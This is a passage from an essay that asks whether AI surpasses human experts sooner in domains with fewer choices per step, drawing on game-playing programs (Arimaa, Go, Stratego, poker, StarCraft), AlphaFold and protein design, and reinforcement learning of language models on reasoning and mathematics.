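Wu also changed what counted as one choice. Choosing single steps instead of whole turns leaves only about 30 options at a time, but if a promising four-step turn proves bad, the program must examine all the other turns that begin with the same step before it can try anything else. Sharp mixed complete turns and single steps in the same list, which made a typical search about 20% faster and made it easier to protect promising turns from being cut short.

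Wu calls Arimaa's large action space one of two major obstacles, and much of his work went into overcoming it. The other was judging who stands better when neither side can easily capture anything. For this he wrote thousands of lines of code by hand and tuned hundreds of numbers. He also points out that having many choices makes a game harder for people too. He thinks people did well at Arimaa partly because its pieces move only one square at a time, so the board changes slowly and people can plan ahead.

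Arimaa's short history suggests that Syed's idea delayed computers less than the eleven human victories imply. Few people worked on Arimaa programs, and they used cheap computers, but they needed only thirteen years. Chess took almost fifty years from the first published design for a chess program, though the comparison is somewhat unfair because Arimaa programmers could borrow most of what chess programmers had learned. Arimaa also had fewer human players, and Wu thought that Sharp had probably needed some luck and was at least close to the level of the top players. Computers might have taken longer to win if Arimaa had had as many serious players as Go.

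### Go and the judgement of positions

Programs cannot search most games to the end, so they have to stop somewhere and estimate who is ahead. In chess, counting the pieces gives a good first estimate, because losing a queen usually loses the game. Deep Blue combined such estimates with a search of 200 million positions per second.

The same approach produced only amateur-level programs at Go. Players place stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines to surround territory, and strong players rarely capture much. A stone never moves, and its influence on the territory may become clear only a hundred moves later. According to Plaat, nobody found a rule of thumb that estimated territory accurately and quickly enough for a program to use. Looking further ahead doesn't help much if the program can't tell whether the positions it reaches are good.

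In 2006 researchers found a partial substitute in Monte Carlo tree search. The program estimates the value of a position by playing many fast, partly random games from there to the end and averaging the results. It plays more of these games from moves that have done well so far. This resembles the GORP algorithm described above, which also learns from random play. According to Hsu's lecture slides *Games solved* (2013), programs reached the first grade of advanced amateur play (1 dan) in 2010 and the third in 2011. In March 2012 a program called Zen beat a professional of the highest grade with a head start of four stones.

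AlphaGo learned the missing judgement. One neural network, first trained on human games, proposed plausible moves, and another estimated who would win. Together they dealt with both the 250 choices and the lack of a rule of thumb, so AlphaGo's success alone doesn't show which had been the bigger obstacle.

Go on a small board suggests that judging positions, rather than the number of moves, was the main obstacle for programs. On a 9×9 board, a player never has more than 81 moves, fewer than the average in shogi. Yet Hsu's slides include a forecast from 2000 in which specialists expected programs to be clearly better than the best humans at chess by 2010, but only equal to them at 9×9 Go. They evidently didn't think a smaller action space would make Go as easy as chess. Backgammon supports the same conclusion, because TD-Gammon learned to judge positions from self-play and reached championship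 level while looking only a little way ahead.

AlphaZero allows a more direct comparison because it learned chess, shogi and Go with one method and no human games. *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reports how long the program trained on each game and when it first outperformed a strong existing program: Stockfish in chess, Elmo in shogi, and the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol in Go. The speeds in the last row come from *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), which describes an earlier version of AlphaZero.

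| | Chess | Shogi | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices per turn | 35 | 92 | 250 |
| Training before it passed the existing program | 4 hours | 2 hours | 30 hours |
| Full training | 9 hours | 12 hours | 13 days |
| Positions examined per second during play | 80,000 | 40,000 | 16,000 |

AlphaZero's full training took longer in games with more choices, as the rule predicts. But it passed the shogi program Elmo in half the time it needed to pass the chess program Stockfish, although shogi has more than twice as many choices. This is probably because Elmo was further from perfect play than Stockfish, so AlphaZero had less to learn before it was ahead. The strength of human experts similarly affects how soon AI exceeds them in other games.

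The times for Go are also longer partly because the board is larger. AlphaZero examined positions five times more slowly in Go than in chess, so the same amount of practice would have taken several times as long. These times also depended on a huge amount of hardware. VentureBeat reported that the system used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips, called TPUs.

Even so, training for Go took less than two weeks longer than training for chess, whereas AlphaGo's victory came nineteen years after Deep Blue's. With a method that learns to evaluate positions for itself, the greater size of Go requires some extra computing. Most of the nineteen years went into finding the method and waiting for hardware that could run it.

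### Poker, Stratego and hidden information

Stratego has fewer choices per turn than chess and fewer positions than Go, but AI exceeded human experts at Stratego nine years later than at Go. In this board wargame, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, including a flag to protect, in one of more than 10^33 possible ways. A piece's type stays hidden from the opponent until it fights.

Hidden information changes what makes a move good. In chess, a winning move still wins if the opponent knows the program will play it. But if a Stratego player marches a piece boldly across the board only when it is the strongest one, the opponent will learn to run away from bold pieces. The player can then bluff by marching a weak piece the same way, but if the player bluffs too often, the opponent will stop retreating and fight. The value of a move therefore depends on how often the player would make the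 same move with other pieces, and the program has to find the right mixture for all of them at once.

The same problem arises in poker, where a player who makes big bets only with strong hands wins little from them. Libratus, built at Carnegie Mellon University, could handle this in 2017 because Texas hold'em players hold only two private cards each, so a program can track the probability of each of the 1,326 possible hands. The huge number of possible bets was a smaller problem. A bet of $5,000 has nearly the same effect as one of $5,001, so Libratus planned with a small selection of bet sizes and worked out finer details as the hand went on.

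Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, explain that the most successful methods needed more computation as the amount of hidden information grew, which ruled them out for Stratego. A computer checking a billion arrangements per second would need about 30 million billion years to check every possible arrangement of the hidden pieces once.

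An industrial research effort on Stratego, DeepMind's DeepNash, published results in 2022. It involved dozens of researchers over several years and computing worth millions of dollars, but the best human players remained ahead. Sokota and Vinitsky's team then built Ataraxos, which cost only a few thousand dollars to train. It works as follows:

1. One neural network learns to arrange the pieces and another learns to move them, both by self-play from random beginnings. In games with hidden information, self-play tends to go round in circles, much as a rock-paper-scissors player might switch from rock to paper to scissors and back. To prevent this, training starts with large changes and a strong penalty on extreme strategies, and then reduces both together.
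2. A third network studies the finished games, where the true arrangement is on record, and learns to guess what the opponent's hidden pieces are.
3. During a match, Ataraxos draws a sample of likely arrangements from this network instead of listing them all. It plays out its candidate moves against each one, adjusts its strategy slightly according to the results, and then chooses.

In 2025 Ataraxos played 20 games of Stratego over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, winning fifteen, drawing four and losing one. Niemeijer has won four world championships and spent more than 600 weeks at the top of the rankings. He was paid extra for each win or draw, and he knew that the program would not adapt to him, so he could look for weaknesses from one game to the next. Sokota and colleagues call the margin unprecedented at the top level of Stratego, where even champions have to take risks.

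Twenty games against one person is a small sample, but Ataraxos also won 38 of 40 games against people attending the 2025 world championship. The match also tested whether Ataraxos shared a problem with StarCraft and early poker programs, which did well until somebody studied them. Niemeijer had the time, skill and financial incentive to find a weakness, and apparently didn't find a reliable one.

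Stratego had the same number of moves and arrangements in 2025 as in 2022, so its size can't explain why a multimillion-dollar effort fell short and a cheap one succeeded. The successful effort used a different method for dealing with hidden information. Better hardware and a simulator that ran millions of moves per second probably helped too. The same approach beat leading players at Barrage, a faster form of Stratego with eight pieces per side. It also outperformed earlier programs in the cooperative card game Hanabi and in dou dizhu, a Chinese card game in which two players team up against a third.

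Stratego may have fallen so late because of both its hidden information and the length of its games. They last about 380 turns on average, compared with about 210 in Go and 70 in chess. But length can't explain why the best methods performed differently in poker and Stratego, because the computation those methods needed depended on the number of hidden possibilities.

### Real-time games

The number of choices did not decide the order in which games fell, and StarCraft II is a clear counterexample. Its players gather resources, build bases and command armies in real time on a map they can only partly see. Because an order can apply to any group of units and any point on the map, estimates of the number of possible actions at a given moment range from 10^50 to 10^200. DeepMind's AlphaStar still beat the professional Grzegorz Komincz 5–0 in December 2018, less than three years after AlphaGo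 beat Lee Sedol at Go.

AlphaStar made a series of smaller choices about what kind of order to give, which units should carry it out, and where, instead of choosing from a list of 10^50 actions. It first learned to imitate people from a large collection of recorded games, which gave it a strong prior. It then improved by playing against a group of other programs, some of which were trained to find its weaknesses.

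The 5–0 result came from games on a single map, in which both sides played the same one of the game's three races. AlphaStar could also see every visible part of the map at once, while a person has to move a camera. A version that used a camera lost a live game to Komincz the following month. The final version, in October 2019, used a camera, had a limit on how fast it could act and played all three races. It ranked above 99.8% of active players, but that doesn't establish that it was better than the best, so the date in the table may be too early.

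In Dota 2, two teams of five compete, and each player controls a character with special abilities. OpenAI Five, a set of five cooperating programs, had between 8,000 and 80,000 actions to choose from at a typical moment. In April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0. But OpenAI allowed only 17 of the game's more than one hundred characters and removed some items that let a player control several units. Afterwards it played the public for a few days under the same restrictions, winning 7,215 games and losing 42. OpenAI Five learned without human examples, but its designers gave it extra rewards for progress within a game, and training took ten months on a very large amount of hardware.

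These restrictions had little effect on the number of actions available at any one moment, because a player controls one character whether the game offers 17 or 117. They mainly reduced the variety of situations the program had to learn about, since every new character changes how the others should play.

Generals.io is much simpler than StarCraft or Dota, but like them it combines hidden information with simultaneous moves. Two players expand their armies across a grid they can't fully see and try to capture each other's base, called the general. On each move, a player chooses a square, a direction and whether to send half or nearly all of the army on that square. Counting the option to pass, this gives nine actions per square and up to 4,761 on the largest grid.

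Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program from scratch, without human games, in seven days on four graphics processors. They rewarded it only for winning. On the public server, the program led all ten weekly rankings over two months and won 82.5% of its 1,147 rated games. It won 74% of its games against one of the two strongest humans and 64% against the other.

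Straka and colleagues' training method also shows what made the game hard to learn. In a real game the two generals start at least 17 steps apart. A program that moves at random hardly ever captures the enemy general from that distance, so it gets almost no feedback to learn from. They therefore began with the generals two to six steps apart, where random play sometimes wins, and increased the distance in five stages. The program had the same kinds of moves throughout, but the feedback came much more often at the start. This fits the effective-horizon theory better than a theory based on the number of actions.

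Generals.io is last in the table, although it is small enough for a program to learn on a single graphics processor. It probably came last mainly because few people had tried it, not because it is difficult. Earlier programs learned in a simulator that ran a few thousand turns per second, while the new simulator runs up to 43 million.

### Early forecasts

Hsu's slides reproduce two sets of published forecasts by specialists in computer games of how well computers would play various games. Victor Allis, Jaap van den Herik and Bob Herschberg made the first set in 1990, for the year 2000. Van den Herik, Uiterwijk and van Rijswijck (2002) reviewed those predictions and made new ones for 2010. Each game gets one of five grades: solved (the result of perfect play from the start is known), clearly above the human champion, equal to the champion, grandmaster (better than most players), or amateur.

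The 1990 forecast was right about ten of the twelve games that have a fairly clear outcome. It correctly predicted that programs would solve five simple games, including Connect Four and go-moku (five in a row), surpass the champions at checkers, Othello and Scrabble, equal the champion at chess, and remain at amateur level in Go. One of the two misses was the African game awari, which wasn't solved until 2002. The other was backgammon, where the best program was about level with the top players rather than clearly above them.

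The outcome in 2010 is reasonably clear for nine games, and the predictions were right for eight of them. As predicted, researchers had solved awari in 2002 and checkers in 2007, and the best Go programs still played at amateur level. The exception was Othello, which nobody solved until 2023.

This record shouldn't be credited to the size of the action space, because the forecasters knew how strong the existing programs were and how fast they were improving, which helps a great deal over ten years. They also studied which measures of size matter, and van den Herik and colleagues concluded that the number of positions matters less for solving a game than its decision complexity, which is roughly the number of lines of play that a program has to examine to prove the result. In the table of games, neither kind of measure is clearly better at predicting when programs beat people. Among the eight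 games with published estimates of both, the rank correlation with the year is 0.78 for the number of possible games and 0.86 for the number of positions.

Go-moku shows that the number of available moves can be a very poor guide to when a game will be solved. A player has about 210 moves per turn, compared with about three in checkers, and the game has around 10^105 positions, compared with at most 10^21. Yet Hsu dates the solution of go-moku to 1995, twelve years before checkers. A player who threatens to complete five in a row forces the opponent to choose from very few replies, so the program that solved the game searched almost entirely for sequences of threats.

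Trends in the strength of existing programs also can't predict a new method that replaces them. The forecasters were right that Go programs would still be amateurs in 2010, but a program beat Lee Sedol six years later. Plaat recalls that experts at the time still expected to wait at least another ten years.

In 2000, people were still better than AI at shogi, Go, no-limit poker and Stratego. Neither the number of choices nor the number of positions would have predicted the order in which AI overtook them. It passed them first at Go, then at poker and shogi within a few months of each other, and at Stratego eight years after that. Ranking the games from fewest choices to most would have put Stratego first, followed by shogi, Go and poker. Ranking them by the number of positions would have put shogi first and Go last.

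## Why did protein structure prediction fall early despite an enormous space of shapes?

Between mastering Go in 2016 and Stratego in 2025, AI also mastered protein structure prediction, a problem with more possible answers than Go has positions. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of proteins, in most cases about as accurately as laboratories can measure them. A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules of twenty kinds, that folds into a particular three-dimensional shape. Biologists can easily read the order of the amino acids from an organism's genes, but the shape, which largely determines what the protein does, is much harder to find out. For more than fifty years nobody could reliably predict it from the sequence.

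Levinthal (1969) estimated in *How to Fold Graciously* that a chain of 150 amino acids could take 10^300 shapes, even if we measure its angles only to about a tenth of a radian, or six degrees. Go, by comparison, has 10^170 positions. Such a chain has about 300 rotations and another 150 angles in its side chains. Ten settings for each of the 300 rotations would be enough to give 10^300 shapes.

Karplus (1997) calculated how long blind search would take for a smaller protein. If a chain of 100 amino acids has 10^70 possible shapes and tries one every hundred-billionth of a second, it needs about 10^52 years to find the right one. Real proteins fold within seconds. Levinthal estimated that they could try at most 10^8 shapes in that time, and concluded that neighbouring amino acids quickly form stable local structures that guide the rest of the chain. The number of possible shapes therefore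 shows how long blind search would take, but not how hard the problem is.

Programmers knew that nature has a shortcut, but they still had to find one they could use. The program that Levinthal (1968) used could improve a shape only until it reached the nearest low-energy arrangement, which was usually not the right one. Simulating the physics in full takes too much computation even for medium-sized proteins. Levinthal hoped that X-ray measurements of enough proteins would eventually reveal which local interactions matter most, and AlphaFold came close to fulfilling that hope.

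### How AlphaFold 2 works

Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, describe a system that turns a sequence into a shape roughly as follows:

1. It looks for related proteins from other organisms in several databases, one of which covers 2.2 billion sequences, and lines them up. Relatives usually fold the same way even when their sequences have drifted apart. Suppose that whenever position 20 changes to a larger amino acid, position 85 changes to a smaller one. The two positions probably touch, although they are far apart along the chain.
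2. A neural network keeps two tables, one of the aligned sequences and one with an entry for every pair of positions. In 48 successive blocks, it updates each table with information from the other. It also enforces simple geometry: if A is close to B and B is close to C, A can't be far from C.
3. Another part of the network treats each amino acid as a loose, rigid piece. All the pieces start at the same point, and the network computes how far to move and turn each one. It can break the chain while doing so, which lets every part move at once without dragging the others along.
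4. The network takes its own output as extra input and repeats the process three times.
5. It estimates how accurate each part of the shape is. AlphaFold runs five separately trained versions and keeps the result with the highest estimate.

The network trained on proteins whose structures laboratories had already measured. After each prediction, the training program aligned the predicted shape with the true one in many different ways and measured how far each atom was from its correct position. It used these distances to calculate how to adjust the network's weights to reduce the error. Each wrong prediction therefore yielded a correction for every atom, whereas a failed attempt at the silent lock rules out only one combination.

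This also explains why AlphaFold never has to search the space of shapes. Jumper and colleagues tracked its progress by training an extra output stage for each of the 48 blocks, which gave them 192 intermediate shapes over the four passes. After the first few blocks, the shapes improved steadily. For some proteins the network found the final structure almost at once, while for ORF8, a protein of the virus that causes COVID-19, it kept rearranging parts nearly to the end. Although Jumper and colleagues call this searching, the network revises a single shape step by step rather than comparing millions of alternatives as a chess program does.

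Protein structure prediction does not support the popular rule's claim that AI will exceed experts sooner where choices are discrete. Atoms' positions in space are continuous, which helped because a prediction that misplaces an atom slightly is better than one that puts it far off, and training can use the difference.

### The 2020 result

The evidence for AlphaFold's accuracy comes mainly from CASP, the Critical Assessment of protein Structure Prediction, a contest held every two years since 1994. According to *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*, teams typically receive protein sequences and have three weeks to predict the structures, which laboratories have just solved but not yet released, so nobody can look up the answers.

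The main score, GDT_TS, runs from 0 to 100. *Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement* describes it as the average of four percentages: the shares of amino acids within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions. (A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide.) If the shares are 70%, 90%, 98% and 100%, the score is 89.5.

AlphaFold 2's median score at CASP14, held in 2020, was 92.4. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* places that score in the range of experimental structures. The table compares AlphaFold 2 with its nearest rivals. The last row adds up how far each group stood above the average on each target, in standard deviations. *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates* gives those totals and names the runner-up as BAKER, the protein designer David Baker's group.

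| CASP14 | AlphaFold 2 | Next best |
|---|---|---|
| Median error, backbone of the chain | 0.96 Å | 2.8 Å |
| Median error, all atoms | 1.5 Å | 3.5 Å |
| GDT_TS on the hardest targets | usually above 80 | below 60 |
| Summed lead over the average | 244.0 | 92.1 |

The first AlphaFold had already won the 2018 round, but by a much smaller margin. *An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough* reports total scores on the harder targets of 68.3 for AlphaFold and 48.2 for the runner-up. Before that, progress had been slow for two decades, and researchers still could not predict the structures of the most difficult proteins.

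### Which experts did it exceed?

AlphaFold beat every team of human modellers in the contest, but those teams had long used software themselves. *Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction* (Moult, Fidelis and colleagues, 2007) noted that fully automatic servers were already approaching the accuracy of human teams in the 2006 round. By 2020, AlphaFold's rivals were largely other programs and the experts who ran them.

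A better test of human ability might be Foldit, a computer game in which players pull and twist a protein on the screen. In *Protein designer David Baker*, Baker recalls that the game began after volunteers who had lent their computers to his group's folding program watched it work on their screen savers and wrote to say that they could do better. To some extent they were right. According to *Design of embodied interfaces for engaging spatial cognition*, the game attracted more than 57,000 players, who outperformed computers at folding tasks. *Determining crystal structures through crowdsourcing and coursework* describes a later contest in which a team of players built a more accurate structure than trained crystallographers, students or automatic programs did.

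In that contest, players fitted a shape to laboratory data, while AlphaFold starts from sequences, so we can't infer from the result who would win at AlphaFold's task. But if hobbyists could outdo specialists, the human baseline was probably not very high. People have a good sense of space but no instinct for the forces between atoms, so this case fits Erdil's expectation that AI will do well where evolution gave humans no special method.

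Laboratory measurement is a much stronger competitor. At CASP14, three targets had data from nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), which infers a structure from how atoms respond in a magnetic field. *AlphaFold Models of Small Proteins Rival the Accuracy of Solution NMR Structures* reports that AlphaFold's predictions fitted the data for two targets at least as well as the laboratories' own structures. The laboratory's structure fitted better for the third, a protein that moves a great deal. About 85% of published crystal structures contain detectable errors, but laboratories supplied both AlphaFold's training data and the answers CASP used to grade it. AlphaFold clearly exceeds laboratories only in speed and cost. It takes about a minute of computing for a protein of 384 amino acids, while laboratory work takes months or years.

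### Stored feedback and new feedback

AlphaFold didn't have to wait those months or years for each structure, because biologists had spent decades depositing their results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. Protein structure prediction could therefore fall early even if slow feedback delays AI. By 2021, biologists had determined the structures of around 100,000 distinct proteins. At six months each, that is 50,000 years of work. The main stage of AlphaFold's training took about a week and went through some ten million examples, or sixteen per second, using the same structures repeatedly.

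A forecaster should therefore separate how fast a domain produces feedback from how much it has already accumulated. Speed matters most for a system that learns by trial and error, because each attempt needs new feedback, whereas the accumulated amount matters most for one that learns from examples. Researchers determined protein structures slowly. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021) reports that, even after decades of work, measured structures covered only 17% of the amino acids in human proteins. But the archive held enough examples to learn from, and what was learned also applied to proteins unlike any in it.

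AlphaFold also used the sequences of related proteins. These record a kind of feedback from an immense number of natural experiments, since organisms with a mutation that ruins an important protein tend to die out. Jumper and colleagues found that accuracy fell substantially when a protein had fewer than about 30 known relatives, while having more than 100 added little. When they removed two large databases of sequences, the average score at CASP14 dropped by 6.1 points. Scores for most proteins hardly changed, but a few fell by more than 20 points.

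The researchers also used predicted structures to add to their training data. An early version of the network predicted shapes for about 350,000 sequences, and they trained a new network on a mixture of its more confident predictions and real measurements, which improved accuracy considerably. This somewhat resembles self-play in games, except that nothing outside the network confirmed that a predicted shape was right, whereas the rules of a game determine who won.

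There still seems to be no quick way to check a new structure. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026) tested general AI agents that write their own code to fold proteins. When the agents had two attempts at the same protein, standard formulas for a shape's physical energy picked the more accurate one barely more often than chance. So AlphaFold succeeded without a simulator or a checker, the two things that made practice so easy in games.

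We can't predict when success will come from the size of the stock of known structures, though. AlphaFold 2 trained only on structures released by April 2018, just before that year's CASP round began. Entrants in that round could have used nearly all the same structures, but they did far worse than AlphaFold 2 did in 2020. The sequence databases grew between the two rounds, but most of the improvement must have come from the method. Someone looking at the archive in 2010 might have guessed that a learning system would one day predict structures well, but would have had little basis for guessing the year.

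### Does prediction count as action?

A defender of the popular rule could reply that AlphaFold is irrelevant because it predicts a shape and doesn't choose an action. The theory supports this reply. In reinforcement learning, an agent finds out only how good its own attempt was, so with 10^300 options it might never find a good one. AlphaFold's training supplied the right answer after every prediction, however wrong, so the number of other wrong answers hardly mattered. AlphaFold's predictions also don't change the protein, whereas a bad move in chess leaves the player in a worse position for the rest of the game. The arguments that large action spaces are hard assume that an agent has to explore, so AlphaFold's success doesn't refute them.

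But the reply makes the rule much less useful for forecasting, because whether a task is action or prediction depends partly on the method, and nobody knows in advance which method will succeed. Foldit presents protein folding as a long series of moves, each with many options and a score, so a forecaster who watched people play it in 2010 could reasonably have classified protein folding as an action task.

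Exempting problems where a system can learn from recorded answers would also exclude some of the rule's successes in games. Sharp, the Arimaa program, relied on a model that predicted which turns experts would choose, and AlphaGo's first network also learned from human games. Under the narrower rule, the size of the action space matters mostly where nobody has recorded good answers and a system must discover them by trial. This rule is easier to defend, but a forecaster who adopts it has to check whether good answers have been recorded before counting the possible actions.

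### Where the stored answers run out

AlphaFold 2 does worst where the Protein Data Bank has the least useful data. It learned to output the structure most likely to appear there, but a protein that switches between several shapes, or has no stable shape, has no single correct structure to predict. 机器之心's *语言模型推理折叠蛋白质？* (2026) reports that structure predictors are still usually limited to one static default shape, and that SimpleX, a start-up, built its model Tetra-1 to explore the alternatives.

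Prediction is also weak for proteins that get their shape from contact with other molecules, and much of the competition has moved to these cases. CASP17, held in Rome in 2026, included tasks on complexes of several proteins, antibodies bound to their targets, and proteins attached to DNA or RNA. *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (毛 and 杨, 2026) reports that a team from Nankai University and the supercomputing centre in Tianjin won several categories. Its system used additional evolutionary data, ran several prediction programs side by side and selected the best of their candidates.

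General-purpose models show the same dependence on data. Zheng's benchmark tested twelve of them on proteins from the 2024 CASP round. The best, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, averaged 56.9 on the GDT_TS scale when it could consult databases of sequences and structures, and 24.1 when it couldn't. Even with the databases, the models scored less than half as much as AlphaFold 3 on proteins with no similar known structure.

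*Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale* (Tu, 2026) tested how well 22 language models could continue the sequences of 668 obscure proteins. Fable 5.2 got the next amino acid right 54% of the time, compared with 9% when Tu shuffled the sequence. The GPT and Gemini models did barely better on real proteins than on shuffled ones. The latest Claude models did best on large protein families, including families that no scientific paper discusses, as one would expect if they had learned from sequence databases.

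Designing a new protein is a harder test. The reply about prediction doesn't apply here, because a designer chooses the sequence. A chain of 60 amino acids allows 20^60, or about 10^78, sequences. No archive lists which of them will attach to a given target, so someone has to make candidates and test them.

In November 2026 OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* presented small proteins whose shapes GPT-6.2 designed by reasoning and writing code. Specialised models then supplied the sequences and screened the candidates. According to ifeng's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), 35 of the 322 designs tested in the laboratory (10.9%) attached to their targets. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design program, reported 19%, though the two figures come from separate experiments.

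Anthropic had a higher success rate in August, when Claude ran a design campaign with existing specialist programs. *Claude designed proteins that worked in a real lab* (Vonk, 2026) reports that 354 of 1,320 designs (27%) worked, and that the working designs covered 14 of 15 targets. Horsman (2026) guesses in *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point* that the laboratory tests cost more than $100,000.

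Wilke (2026), in *Anthropic has not solved the peptide-binder design problem*, had wondered why Claude did better than human protein engineers with the same tools. He now attributes Claude's advantage mainly to ESMFold2, a recent structure predictor that Anthropic's instructions told Claude to use for scoring designs. ESMFold2 learned from old measurements, so it could quickly estimate what a new measurement would show. With its help, AI apparently outdid human experts at a task with a vast action space and slow feedback. The estimates are rough, since nearly three quarters of the designs still failed. Before a design that attaches to its target can become a medicine, researchers must also test whether it is stable, affects the right process in the body and is safe.

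## Why did language and mathematics fall despite an almost unlimited number of choices?

A chain of 60 amino acids has about 10^78 possible sequences, while a 1,000-token answer (about 750 words) from a language model with a 100,000-token vocabulary has 10^5,000 possible forms. Yet language models were writing competent letters and essays well before a program beat the world's best Stratego player in 2025. If AI exceeded people at tasks in order of the number of choices, writing would come long after every board game.

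Nearly all of those 10^5,000 answers are gibberish, and a model learns to avoid them in pretraining. It predicts each token in an enormous amount of text from the ones before it, and after each prediction, training adjusts its weights to make the true next token more probable. As with AlphaFold, the right answer is available after every prediction, so the number of wrong answers hardly matters. The model learns a prior over continuations. After "The capital of France is", it gives almost all the probability to one token and very little to the other 99,999 combined.

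### Perplexity

Researchers use *perplexity* to measure how far a prior narrows the options. It is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model has to choose among at each step. To calculate it, they take a text the model hasn't seen and multiply the probabilities the model gave to each token that actually came next. They then take the nth root, where n is the number of tokens, and divide 1 by the result. If four tokens had probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/10 and 1/125, the product is 1/10,000, the fourth root is 1/10 and the perplexity is 10. A model that had learned nothing would give every token the same probability and have a perplexity of 100,000.

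If pretraining reduces a model's perplexity to 10, an answer of 1,000 tokens involves 10^1,000 effective choices instead of 10^5,000. This is still far more than the 10^170 positions in Go, so by this measure writing a two-page letter should be much harder than playing Go.

### The chance of an acceptable answer

Difficulty here depends on the chance that a single attempt is acceptable, usually written *p*, rather than on perplexity, which reflects how hard it would be to reproduce one particular text word for word. *p* is the sum of the probabilities of all the acceptable answers. Someone who asks for a letter of complaint to a landlord will accept any of a vast number of letters. If each good letter has a probability of 10^−1,000 and there are 10^999 of them, *p* is 0.1. The combination lock was hard because only one combination worked, but in writing the number of good answers grows along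 with the number of bad ones.

For everyday writing, p is probably high enough that the size of the action space doesn't matter. If nine in ten of the letters a model drafts are good enough, the user can take the first one and at worst ask again.

For harder tasks p may be very small, and then a checker helps a lot. Suppose p is 0.001. The chance that 1,000 independent attempts all fail is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%, so at least one succeeds about 63% of the time. With 3,000 attempts, that rises to about 95%. A user with a checker can keep the attempt that passes, but a user without one doesn't know which answer to keep, and picking one at random is no better than making a single attempt.

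Longer answers tend to have a lower p because there are more places to go wrong. The table shows the chance of getting a whole answer right if each step is equally reliable and a single mistake makes the answer wrong.

| Chance of getting each step right | 10 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | about 1 in 10^15 |
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% |

### What reinforcement learning adds

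After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning to raise p. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes two sources of reward. One is a second model, trained on people's choices among several answers to predict which they prefer. The other is a program that checks the outcome, which is possible in much of mathematics and coding. Rewards from such programs became central to "reasoning" models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, which write out long chains of thought before they answer.

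In outline, a common version called GRPO has the model write several answers to the same problem, say eight, and the checker gives each right answer 1 point and each wrong answer 0. The training program subtracts the group's average from each score. If two of the eight are right, the average is 0.25, so the right answers score +0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25. The program then makes the tokens in answers with positive scores slightly more probable and those in the others slightly less.

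If all eight answers are wrong, they all score zero and the model learns nothing from them. This happens in about 10% of groups when each answer's chance of being correct, p, is 0.25, but in more than 99% when p is 0.001. A model that chose tokens at random would almost never write a correct answer, so pretraining has to come first. The effective horizon reflects the same requirement in games, where random play must sometimes reach a reward.

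Researchers disagree about whether this training gives a model new abilities or only makes it use existing ones more reliably. They often test this with *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Given enough attempts, the original model should solve the same problems as the trained model if training only improved reliability, but should still fail some of them if training added new abilities.

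Much of the evidence supports sharpening. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) cites several studies from 2025 which found that models already backtrack and check their own work before any reinforcement learning. Venhoff and colleagues concluded that the training mainly teaches models when to do so. In 2026, Wang and colleagues started a pretrained model's answer with a short cue, such as "Alright" for Qwen3, and recovered much of the gain from reinforcement learning. A cue that short can't teach a model much mathematics, so the model must already have had much of the ability.

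*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) also points to evidence on the other side, from experiments with artificial tasks such as Countdown, where the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. Such tasks let researchers separate basic skills from the ability to combine them, and in these experiments pass@k rose substantially after training. The paper's own explanation is that training makes the model more reliable at short sub-tasks it can already sometimes solve, and that the model can then chain these into solutions it never produced before.

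If that is right, the two sides disagree less than they seem to. In the table above, raising the reliability of each step from 50% to 99% only sharpens a skill the model already has. For a problem with ten steps, the original model would also succeed if it had a few thousand attempts. But with fifty steps it would need about 10^15, too many to run in practice, while the trained model succeeds more often than not. Whether we call that a new ability depends on how many attempts we allow the original model. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* also supports a position between the two sides. It altered one pretrained model's choices on hard competition problems to find out which choices account for the gain, and concluded that reinforcement learning contributes a few decisions that the original model would not make.

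Games provide clearer examples of discovery. In *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), DeepMind's David Silver recalls how AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without human games, developed over 40 days of training. It first rediscovered the standard corner sequences that people had refined over centuries, then dropped some in favour of its own, which professionals now study. Dharna and colleagues infer that learning from rewards can produce knowledge no human had. But that result may not carry over fully to language models. Almost every game of Go has a winner, so self-play provides something to learn from, whereas a model can fail every attempt at a hard enough mathematical problem.

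### Mathematics

Mathematics is the strongest case against the claim that AI succeeds first where there are few choices. At any step of a proof, a mathematician can introduce any of infinitely many numbers, functions or intermediate claims. Yet in 2026 AI helped settle some of the most famous open problems.

Mathematics also has an unusually good checker. For most of the field's history, people had to check proofs by hand, and a tiny error could invalidate a proof that had seemed finished. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes how Lean, a proof assistant introduced in 2013, reduces the need for checking by hand. A mathematician writes the proof in a programming language, and a small core program called the kernel accepts it only if every step follows from the axioms by fixed rules, regardless of how anyone found the steps.

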